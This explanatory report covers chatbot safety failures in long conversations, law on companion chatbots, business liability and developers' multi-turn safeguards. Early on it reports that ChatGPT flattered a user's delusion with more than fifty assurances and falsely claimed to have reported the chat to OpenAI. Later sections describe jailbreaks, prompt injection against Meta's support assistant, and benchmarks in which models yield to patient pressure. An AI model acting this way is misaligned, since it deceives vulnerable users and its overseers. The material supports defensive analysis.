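Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, had no psychiatric history when he began discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had found a mathematical formula that would change the world. He asked whether it was true, and at one point whether the chatbot was just hyping him up. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report, in a summary for clinicians, that the chatbot assured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real.

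The episode lasted about three weeks, and Brooks got out of it with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). He told the New York Times that it left him shaken, worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder, and feeling betrayed by the technology. He later sued OpenAI, and his case is one of the 12 in the California proceeding.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the whole conversation, which runs to about a million words. He found, Fortune writes, that when Brooks tried to raise the alarm, ChatGPT repeatedly told him it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, though it had no means of doing so. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that the claims were convincing enough to make Adler doubt his own expertise. OpenAI and MIT had already developed classifiers for studying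 emotional use of ChatGPT that could have detected the problem. When Adler ran a sample of the replies through them, they flagged most of it for excessive agreement.

The false reports may have done particular harm. Someone who believes the company has received an alert has less reason to contact it, and may take the lack of a reply as a sign that nothing is wrong. An operator could prevent this by giving the assistant a real way to report a conversation, or by training it to say it has none.

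Fifty assurances sound like strong evidence, but they carried almost no information. A confirmation should raise the odds that a claim is true only by the ratio

P(yes | true) / P(yes | false)

where P(yes | true) is the chance that the model confirms a real discovery and P(yes | false) the chance that it confirms an imaginary one. If it confirmed 95 per cent of real discoveries and 90 per cent of imaginary ones, a single "yes" would raise the odds by about 6 per cent. Asking again in the same conversation adds even less, because the model's earlier "yes" is already in its input. Brooks did what a careful person might do and checked repeatedly, but each time he checked with the same source.

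Gemini's answer was more useful because it came from outside the conversation. It may have differed because Gemini's input didn't include three weeks of mutual encouragement, or because Gemini is a different model. Giving the same summary to a new ChatGPT conversation would have helped separate these explanations. One successful second opinion also doesn't show that chatbots can reliably check one another.

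It isn't clear that any safeguard weakened in Brooks's case. He asked for nothing that a model would normally refuse, and the model may have been poor at recognising delusion from the start. OpenAI wrote in a post on 4 August 2025 that in rare instances GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". If so, the length of the conversation mattered mainly because it gave the belief time to grow. To show that the model got worse, we would have to compare its responses to similar claims early and late in the transcript.

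Psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and colleagues examined 17 similar cases that the press had described in detail between April and June 2025. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), some people believed that they had uncovered a hidden truth or had a spiritual mission. Others thought they were talking to a conscious or god-like AI, or became romantically attached to it. In several cases, the person moved from harmless practical use to a consuming fixation. Journalists chose these cases because they were striking, so they show how such episodes can develop but not how common they are.

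Many articles call this "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* explains that the term isn't a clinical diagnosis. It covers both people who develop delusions during heavy chatbot use and people whose existing delusions deepen. Lack of sleep, stimulants and undiagnosed illness can also contribute to a psychotic episode. Heavy use can be a symptom too, since a person becoming manic may sleep less and talk more, including to a chatbot. Even when a transcript shows that the replies encouraged a belief, readers can't tell from it what would have happened without them.

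### How many people show signs of crisis?

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares are roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

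These people showed signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, but ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause it. Many would have been unwell anyway, and some probably turned to the chatbot because they were. The signs are also so rare that small detection errors could distort the estimates. A method that wrongly flagged one in a thousand users with no signs of psychosis or mania would produce about 800,000 false cases, more than the entire estimate. It would also miss people who never said anything explicit. The estimates are best treated as order-of-magnitude figures, but even a tenth of them would be a large number of people.

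The same announcement describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI says the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in tests, the share of responses that met the standards rose from 27 to 92 per cent for psychosis and from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide.

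heise online's *ChatGPT* observes that more than 20 per cent of responses would still fall short. This is true only as a share of the earlier failures. On the suicide test, failures dropped from 23 to 9 in every hundred responses, a reduction of about 61 per cent. On the psychosis test they dropped from 73 to 8, or by about 89 per cent. Neither result falls within the range of 65 to 80 per cent, so OpenAI presumably measured the headline reduction in some other way. As it later did for Astra, OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the failure rates in ordinary use should be lower.

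OpenAI claims that the updated model is more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations. According to heise online, "reliable" here means that the model responds as OpenAI's own specification says it should. OpenAI also built the test and reported the score. What the figure means for a user depends on whether it counts whole conversations or single replies. If it counts conversations, up to one long conversation in 20 contains a failure. If it counts replies and failures are independent, a 95 per cent rate means that a conversation with 50 sensitive replies would have no failures only about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077).

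Adler has warned about relying on such figures. AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", he wrote, in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University. His warning is a reason to want outside tests, but it doesn't make the number false. OpenAI also published its estimates of how many of its users are in crisis, though it had reasons not to. The most informative result would be reliability at different conversation lengths, because a model could score 95 per cent by staying steady throughout or by starting near 100 and ending much lower.

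### What the law requires

Lawmakers have focused on companion chatbots, which maintain something like a personal relationship with the user. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, California's SB 243 in January 2026, and China's rules on human-like AI services on 15 July 2026. The table lists the Chinese requirements from the internet regulator's December 2025 draft. The final rules, which companies have to follow, may differ.

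| Rule | Reminder | Response to a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Tells every user at the start, and at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human | The operator must try to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services |
| California, SB 243 | Tells known minors at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | The operator must publish and follow a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, including referral to crisis services |
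| China, draft of December 2025 | Prompts users to pause after two hours of continuous use | A person takes over the conversation when a user explicitly speaks of suicide or self-harm, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |

California requires less disclosure to adults than New York does. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. But SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue the operator, while in New York the attorney general enforces the law. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

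Whether the two state laws cover a general assistant depends on their definitions. New York's law applies to systems that remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, but it excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Adam Raine started with schoolwork and Brooks with thought experiments, and neither was using ChatGPT as a companion at that stage. A company could argue that its assistant isn't a companion, even though some people come to use it that way.

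### Do reminders address the failure?

OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025, before any of these rules took effect. During a long session, a box appears with the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The announcement includes no evidence that the reminders change what people do.

If accumulated text distorts the model's replies, a reminder on the screen doesn't correct them. Once the user dismisses it, the model continues from the same conversation. The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 come closer to addressing the problem, because they are meant to help the model recognise risk that becomes clear only over time.

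A timer also measures the wrong kind of length, because the three-hour rules count continuous use, but the Brooks conversation lasted three weeks and the one alleged in Raine about five months. Someone who talked to a companion for two and a half hours every evening would spend more than 52 hours with it in three weeks without ever reaching three hours in one sitting. China's proposed two-hour limit would apply to that person, but not to someone who stopped after an hour and 50 minutes.

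Many of these users already know that the chatbot isn't human, so the notice gives them no new information. Brooks knew that he was talking to a machine, and its apparent expertise may have helped persuade him. A person who thinks they have found a conscious AI also agrees that it isn't human. The notice is more likely to help a child who is unsure whether they are talking to a person.

Breaks may still help, because they give a tired person a chance to sleep, eat or talk to someone, and lack of sleep can make a delusion worse. A reminder to check an important belief with another person, or at least in a new conversation, would be closer to what helped Brooks. A company that makes AI companions has little commercial reason to send its users elsewhere, so a regulator would probably have to require such a reminder.

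The crisis response requirements deal more directly with what OpenAI described, since failing to respond properly to suicidal intent late in a conversation could breach them. But compliance is hard to check. California's reports will count referrals, and a high count can mean that a safeguard works well, or that the same person keeps returning in distress and the referrals aren't helping. If OpenAI's account of the Raine transcript is right, that one user would have added more than 100 to the total.

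China's proposal goes furthest because it has a person take over the conversation from the model. This requires trained staff at all hours and gives companies strong reasons to monitor intimate conversations closely. It also depends on the user saying something explicit, and someone like Brooks, who was convinced he had made a great discovery, would have had no reason to do so.

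## What does a business take on when it builds its own assistant?

When a hospital, shop or bank builds an assistant on another company's model, it becomes partly responsible for making that assistant safe. The developer trains the model and decides what it should refuse for every business that uses it. The business writes the instructions, chooses settings and filters, and connects the assistant to its own data and tools. It also has to deal with complaints, because customers usually see only the business's name.

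### Who controls what

Three large Australian chains, Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings, have begun using assistants that run on models from suppliers such as OpenAI and Google, according to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots*. Under Australian consumer law, the retailer is responsible for what its assistant tells shoppers. Sometimes a third company adapts a supplier's model for one trade and sells the result to many businesses.

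| Part of the assistant | Who controls it | How a long conversation can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Developer | The model's earlier replies make further help a more likely continuation |
| Written instructions | Business | A short rule competes with pages of later text |
| Settings, such as reasoning | Business, within the developer's options | A cheaper setting may leave the model less resistant to persistence |
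| Filters | Developer, business or both | Each message looks harmless alone, or the filter doesn't cover the business's own rules |
| Connected data | Business | The user collects restricted details a little at a time |
| Tools | Business | The user persuades the model to request an action, and the software carries it out |

A developer can't train a model on every rule its customers need. Bunnings, a hardware chain, had to tighten its safeguards after its assistant explained how to replace the plug on an extension cord, a job that is illegal in Queensland without a licence. Bunnings was much better placed than the model's developer to foresee the problem.

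A vendor's single-prompt score therefore covers very little of the finished product. Conley and Chang note that HarmBench, a widely used test of 510 harmful behaviours, and AILuminate, which has more than 43,000 prompts, both test one prompt and one reply at a time. Such a score measures how the model handles an opening message before the business has added anything. The business can then make the product safer with good instructions and filters, or less safe with other changes. For example, turning off reasoning roughly doubled the success rate of multi-turn attacks on one Grok model in Cisco's test.

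### When a patient doesn't accept the refusal

Medicine is a useful test case because patients with no bad intentions also push back. A frightened person who gets no answer may say that they can't reach a doctor, or that a nurse recommended the treatment. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) turned 466 risky patient questions into four-turn conversations of this kind. The questions cover harmful advice, diagnosis, unlicensed practice such as prescribing, health misinformation and discrimination. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, scored each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

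In one version, the patient's follow-up messages came from a fixed script that used urgency, claims of authority and emotional appeals. In another, GPT-4o-mini played the patient and chose its approach after reading each reply. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies at each turn.

| Model answering the patient | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed script | 34.5 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
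| GPT-4.1-mini, adaptive patient | 34.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adaptive patient | 31.8 | 28.3 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, adaptive patient, with a classifier | 17.2 | 46.1 | 29.0 | 26.6 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed so little on the opening question that the gap could have been chance, so a hospital that compared them on single prompts might have bought the cheaper one. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies 19 times as often as Claude. Claude's replies became more careful as the pressure continued, and the share that explicitly named the manipulation rose from 0.9 per cent on the first turn to 38.8 per cent on the fourth. The simulated patient didn't need much of an argument to get GPT-4.1-mini to give way, and about half of the patient's second messages only restated the request.

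Claude's good result depends partly on which model played the patient. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played that role, the unsafe rate at the second turn was 49.4 per cent instead of 28.3. The later turns of that test are unusable because the model playing the patient increasingly refused to write manipulative messages, and the software passed on its refusals as if they were the patient's words. The 4.1 per cent therefore measures resistance to a fairly clumsy attacker, so it may be about right for a worried patient but not for someone skilled.

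"Unsafe" is also a broad label here. Of GPT-4.1-mini's 466 replies at the fourth turn, about 367 counted as unsafe, but only 38 were full violations. On diagnosis questions, 69.7 per cent of its replies were unsafe before the patient had applied any pressure, so persistence explains little of that weakness. Pressure mattered much more on misinformation, where the unsafe rate rose from 15.0 to 83.8 per cent. A hospital choosing among today's models should test them with the same method rather than rely on these percentages.

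### How much did the classifier help?

The classifier in the table's last row read each message together with the conversation before it. When it detected a risk, the software added a warning to the patient's message without blocking anything. GPT-4.1-mini then answered with the warning in view, which named the type of risk and described how the model should behave. At the fourth turn, the warnings cut the share of unsafe replies by 52 percentage points. The classifier identified the right type of risk only 48.5 per cent of the time by then, but even a warning about the wrong risk apparently made the replies safer. At the second turn, nearly half of the replies were unsafe even with the warnings.

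Sheoran and Hao tried two models as the classifier and measured false alarms on 100 harmless prompts. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 45 per cent of these prompts and missed 5.4 per cent of the harmful questions. Claude Sonnet wrongly flagged 16 per cent and missed 0.86 per cent. The researchers used only the GPT-4.1-mini classifier in the conversations, so the study doesn't show whether the more accurate one would have protected patients better.

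They conclude that a 45 per cent rate would mean false alarms on nearly half of safe patient questions. This is probably too pessimistic, because the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that deliberately resemble unsafe ones, and weren't written by patients. A hospital would have to measure the rate on its own traffic. The result matters a great deal because harmful requests are rare. If a share *h* of messages is harmful, and the classifier catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the share of its flags that are correct is

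*hd* / [*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*]

If one message in 100 is harmful, only about 6 per cent of flags would be correct at Claude Sonnet's rates. If its false-alarm rate were 1 per cent instead of 16, about half would be correct. A hospital might accept many false flags if each one only makes a reply more cautious, but not if each one ends the conversation. Sheoran and Hao did not measure how the warnings affected answers to legitimate questions.

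### Can better instructions solve the problem?

The models in that study had no operator instructions. Sheoran and Hao treat their results as a lower limit on the safety of a finished product, but that is true only if the business's additions make the model safer. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested this on 20 models. In each of its 600 conversations, a patient presses the model for five turns to agree with an unsafe belief, for example that a worrying symptom needs no care. Across all models and instructions, unsafe agreement rose from 5.9 per cent of first replies to 75.7 per cent of last replies.

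Instructing the model not to give in to the user lowered the average rate of unsafe agreement over the five turns from 58.0 to 43.9 per cent, and the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply from 92.9 to 77.8 per cent. Giving the model a persona without that instruction made almost no difference. Joy and Farhan counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief at all, even with warnings attached, so these figures include some milder failures. But a business that relied on instructions alone would still have a serious problem.

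The choice of model mattered more. Unsafe agreement ranged from 21.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini to 67.9 per cent for a small version of Google's Gemma. Turning up the reasoning setting delayed the first unsafe reply on three of the four models that Joy and Farhan compared, but brought it forward on Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini. A business can't assume that a setting that protected someone else's assistant will protect its own.

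Some businesses also train a model further on specialist material, and the evidence is mixed on whether this makes the model less safe. In *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese medical test, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns, and to below 4.0 for models specialised in medicine. They suggest that specialist training may create new weaknesses. In Joy and Farhan's test, however, Google's medical version of Gemma had an unsafe agreement rate of 47.6 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for the ordinary version of the same size. The two tests used different models, languages and scoring, so the only safe course for a business is to repeat its safety tests after any further training.

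### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

In 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe for $1, though the car's starting price was $58,195. VentureBeat reports that he first told the chatbot how to answer him, then made his offer. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), the dealer had bought the chatbot from Fullpath, a software company that had adapted ChatGPT for car dealers and had several hundred dealers using it. The weakness in Fullpath's product soon led to similar incidents at other dealers that used it.

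Fullpath's chief executive said people had spent hours on such attempts and that far more had failed than succeeded. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed the chatbot often refused. The $1 offer wasn't legally binding, and the main harm to the dealer was embarrassment.

A case from February 2026, known only from the shop owner's account, closely resembles the example of the invented shop described earlier. The British owner wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked his AI assistant into a 25 per cent discount, then negotiated it up to 80 per cent and placed an order worth more than £8,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*. The persuasion took about an hour, and the assistant made up a discount code that didn't exist in the shop's system, according to Championat's Russian-language report *В Великобритании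 покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*. The customer threatened to sue, but the owner cancelled the order.

An assistant can also cost a business money when nobody is trying to trick it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, although the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt relied on this answer and bought two tickets, but Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

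Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct rule, but he saw no reason customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada gave him no information about how the chatbot worked. The customer's chat took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

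Rivers applied the existing law of negligent misrepresentation, so the decision doesn't make a business liable for everything its assistant writes. A customer has to prove, among other things, that the company was careless and that it was reasonable to rely on what it said. Someone who spends an hour talking an assistant into an 80 per cent discount would find it hard to prove that relying on it was reasonable, while Moffatt had only asked an ordinary question. Honest customers, who far outnumber people trying to trick the assistant, may therefore be a greater legal risk to a business.

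BMW Toronto's chatbot made an ordinary mistake of this kind in 2026. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that it offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car, over $7,000 more than the dealer meant to pay. According to the sales manager, an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the customer's loan balance as the dealer's offer. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented this error. The dealer honoured the offer after the broadcaster CBC got in touch.

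Whether reliance on an assistant is reasonable depends partly on how the business presents it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* contrasts a chatbot that gives office hours on a public page with one inside a customer's account that knows the customer's name. It also describes how a bank could miss a legal deadline without the assistant giving a wrong answer, if a customer disputes a payment in the chat and the assistant replies politely but never passes the dispute on.

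Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) expects English courts to reason much as Rivers did, although his decision doesn't bind them. It lists two questions as unsettled: how often a business should test its assistant's answers, and who is responsible when another company supplies the AI. A business can partly settle the second question in advance through its contract with the supplier, which can divide the cost of errors between them, as Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains.

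### What changes when the assistant can act?

An assistant with tools can start a refund payment itself, whereas a chatbot that only writes text can promise a refund but needs someone else to pay it. The business gives the model a list of available actions, and the model uses one by writing a short command, such as a refund with an order number and an amount. The business's software carries out the command, so the money may be gone before anyone reads the transcript. The software also adds the result to the conversation, where the model can use it to choose the next step.

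In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House. Meta put the number at 20,225, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* adds that Meta considers this an upper limit, because some requests may have come from the real owners. The attacks began around 17 April. Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May and then switched the tool off.

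Meta said that the tool itself "worked properly" and blamed a bug in separate software, which failed to check that the email address in a reset request belonged to the account. Security experts told Reuters that the attack was a case of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a model to misuse its powers (Khaleej Times, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift said the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Either way, the fix is the same. If the software had refused to send a reset link to an unknown address, the attackers could not have got one, whatever they wrote to the assistant.

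The attackers succeeded without a long conversation, and by most accounts they simply asked. Meta also made both the model and the product, so the case doesn't show what happens when one company builds on another's model. But a business using someone else's model knows less about how it behaves than Meta knew about its own, so it has even more reason to put the important checks outside the model.

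The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes the failure as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that has more powers than its user and uses them on the user's behalf. A language model is badly suited to this role because it receives both legitimate requests and malicious instructions as text and can't reliably tell them apart. For steps that are hard to reverse, the article recommends a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the email address already on file.

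The same idea works for the tools that a shop, bank or hospital might connect:

- For refunds, the software can require that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, limit the amount to what they paid and return it only to the original card.
- For records, it can search only that customer's or patient's file, so the model never has anyone else's details to reveal.
- For code, it can run the program in an isolated environment with no passwords and no access to other systems.

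These limits hold however long the conversation lasts and however badly the user has misled the model. They also reduce the damage when the model fails. If an assistant handles *n* conversations, makes a wrongful refund with probability *p* and loses an average of *L* each time, the expected loss is *npL*. In an invented example with 20,000 conversations a month, a probability of one in a thousand and an average loss of £200, that is £4,000 a month. If staff had to approve every refund above £25, the expected loss from automatic refunds would be at most £500 a month, even though the model was no harder to fool. But *p* won't stay constant once a trick becomes public, and videos of the Instagram method circulated on Telegram. A business therefore also needs a limit on total refunds and someone who notices when they suddenly rise.

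### What buyers and regulators ask for

Conley and Chang suggest that businesses hold back a new release if results worsen by more than three percentage points on any of the attack techniques or subject areas that previously caused the most trouble. They chose three points because it is slightly above the largest margin of error in their single-prompt tests. A smaller test would have a wider margin of error and need a higher threshold.

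A business should run such tests on the finished assistant, with its own instructions, data and filters in place and its tools connected to dummy accounts. A few hundred conversations are enough to rule out frequent failures. If *n* independent test conversations produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. For 300 clean conversations, that means fewer than about one in 100 similar attempts would succeed. The result doesn't apply to different kinds of attack, and the business has to repeat the tests when the developer replaces the model. The testers also need to react to the assistant's replies. In Sheoran and Hao's test, the rate of unsafe replies at the fourth turn was about 20 percentage points lower with the fixed script than with the adaptive patient.

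The law on companion chatbots requires specific features, such as reminders and crisis referrals, but the rules on testing are much more general. In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act calls for robustness and cybersecurity testing of high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 according to Conley and Chang. An assistant's classification depends on what it does, and one that only tells shoppers about opening hours is unlikely to count as high-risk. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for adversarial testing, which imitates an attacker, in its AI Risk Management Framework and its guidance on generative AI.

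Conley and Chang wrote in May 2026 that neither the EU's provisions nor NIST's guidance specified whether such tests must span several turns. If they are right, a company could report a robustness test that used only single prompts without contradicting either text. The EU and NIST could both publish more detailed requirements before the EU duties begin in December 2027, so a business preparing for them should check the latest versions.

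FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told them in its 2026 oversight report to develop procedures for AI agents that may act beyond what the user intended, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Businesses can also buy insurance. Since May 2025, Lloyd's of London has offered cover through a startup called Armilla for court claims by customers or others harmed by an AI product that performs badly. To price this cover, an insurer has to estimate how often the finished assistant will fail.

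## How do developers protect a whole conversation?

A business can limit what its assistant can do, but most of the safeguards that track a conversation from turn to turn come from the model's developer. Developers combine several safeguards because each covers a different amount of text. In the table, safety summaries are OpenAI's short notes on earlier signs of danger, and account review means that staff read chats that software has flagged.

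| Safeguard | Widest view | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Conversation: everything in the model's input | As the model writes its reply | Earlier conversations, unless memory or notes bring them in |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Message: the user's text, or the reply on its own | Before or during the reply | Meaning that depends on both together |
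| Exchange classifier | Exchange: the reply and what led up to it | During the reply | Subjects outside its rules, and other conversations |
| Safety summaries | Several conversations, reduced to notes | When a later request touches on a serious risk | Signs that never made it into a note |
| Account review | Account: all of one customer's chats | After software flags something | Second accounts and other companies' products |

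### Training the model on conversations

In a common form of safety training, the developer gives the model a harmful request with a safe reply and an unsafe one, then adjusts the model to make the safe reply more likely. *TRACE* used 400 such examples, none of them a conversation. The researchers left conversations out so that they could use seven sets of multi-turn attacks to test how well training on single messages protects against them.

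Other experiments suggest that some of the protection is lost. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, compared four existing training methods with one designed for conversations. Models trained with the existing methods remained vulnerable when an attacker spread a harmful purpose over several turns, and the new method did better. In one stage of the training, 40 per cent of the data consisted of health and financial consultations without any refusals, presumably so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse whole subjects. The gains were largest on an older model with weak safeguards, so current commercial models may benefit less.

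*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that training on the early risky turns of an attack, as well as the final one, made models more resistant while avoiding unnecessary refusals. This makes sense because a model that learns to refuse only the last step may give most of the help before it refuses.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that its safety-trained model kept an advantage over a rival in multi-turn attacks, but the test had only five dialogues. The safety-trained model failed in two of them and the rival in three.

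Safety training covers the whole conversation without a second system. Its weakness is that the same model both writes the reply and decides whether to refuse, so earlier turns that make it more likely to help also make it less likely to refuse.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

A classifier avoids this problem because a separate model, which wrote none of the conversation, makes the decision. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version of its classifiers. The developer starts with a "constitution", here a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the list permits school chemistry but forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

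A model without safety training then writes example questions and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples to add variety, and generates simulated attacks, some spread over several turns. Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the software stops the reply.

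Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. The aim was to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

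The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have sold it. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, added about 19 refusals across 5,000 conversations, raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74 per cent. A filter that covers more subjects will tend to block more legitimate requests.

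According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the classifiers cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The 86 per cent is the rate for a model with safety training but no classifiers. The researchers had kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, so the training alone stopped about one in seven attacks that would otherwise have worked.

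A second comparison gave a similar result. The researchers ran a sample of the human testers' attacks against different versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time without safety training and 14 per cent with it, so training stopped roughly one in eight that would otherwise have worked. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2 per cent, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5 per cent. These testers were trying to get past the classifiers and had often disguised their questions heavily. Safety training probably does more against plainly worded requests. The model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also now several generations old.

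### What changed in the 2026 version

The first system's two classifiers worked separately, and testers exploited the gap between them, as described earlier. Disguising a request often made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one method of disguise and to 32.3 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues still considered the gap serious because attackers could probably find disguises that reduced accuracy less. They closed the gap in three steps.

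They first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier. It worked without the output classifier but added about 50 per cent to the cost of the safeguards.

The second step reduced the computation needed. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10 per cent of them to a larger, more accurate one. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because the small classifier never refused an exchange itself.

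The last step made the first check almost free. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it writes, and these depend on all the text in its input. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. During training, they averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger it. The probe checks all traffic and passes on about 5.5 per cent. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier:

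final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Added computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
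| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A "serious weakness" is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The original classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The newer version adds 3.5 per cent of that amount, or about 0.8 per cent, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 per cent. At that price, a developer has little financial reason to leave the safeguard off.

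The new design cut refusals by about a third compared with the earlier design, which the researchers rebuilt for their comparison and which refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent fall from the 2025 version, but this overstates the new design's effect. It also compares a 2025 rate per conversation with a 2026 rate per query, and a long conversation contains many queries.

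The evidence on resistance to jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. No published success rate for the final system can be compared directly with the earlier fall from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Testers found 0.019 serious weaknesses per thousand queries in the earlier system and 0.005 in the new one, but the second rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 queries. At the old rate, that many queries would have produced about 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The target questions and the payment rules also changed between tests.

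Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Paid testers hadn't found one for the two-stage system either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Other researchers have therefore reviewed the paper, though Anthropic ran the tests.

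These classifiers screen for help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. They would have let through both the dating fraud described earlier and the encouragement Allan Brooks received, because neither breaks the rules in the constitution.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A classifier that reads an entire conversation will still miss a warning sign from an earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes safety summaries as a way to carry such signs forward. Suppose a user writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague, and on Thursday, in a new conversation, asks how to find out where someone lives. Thursday's question is ordinary by itself, so the model can treat it differently only if its input includes something about Monday's conversation.

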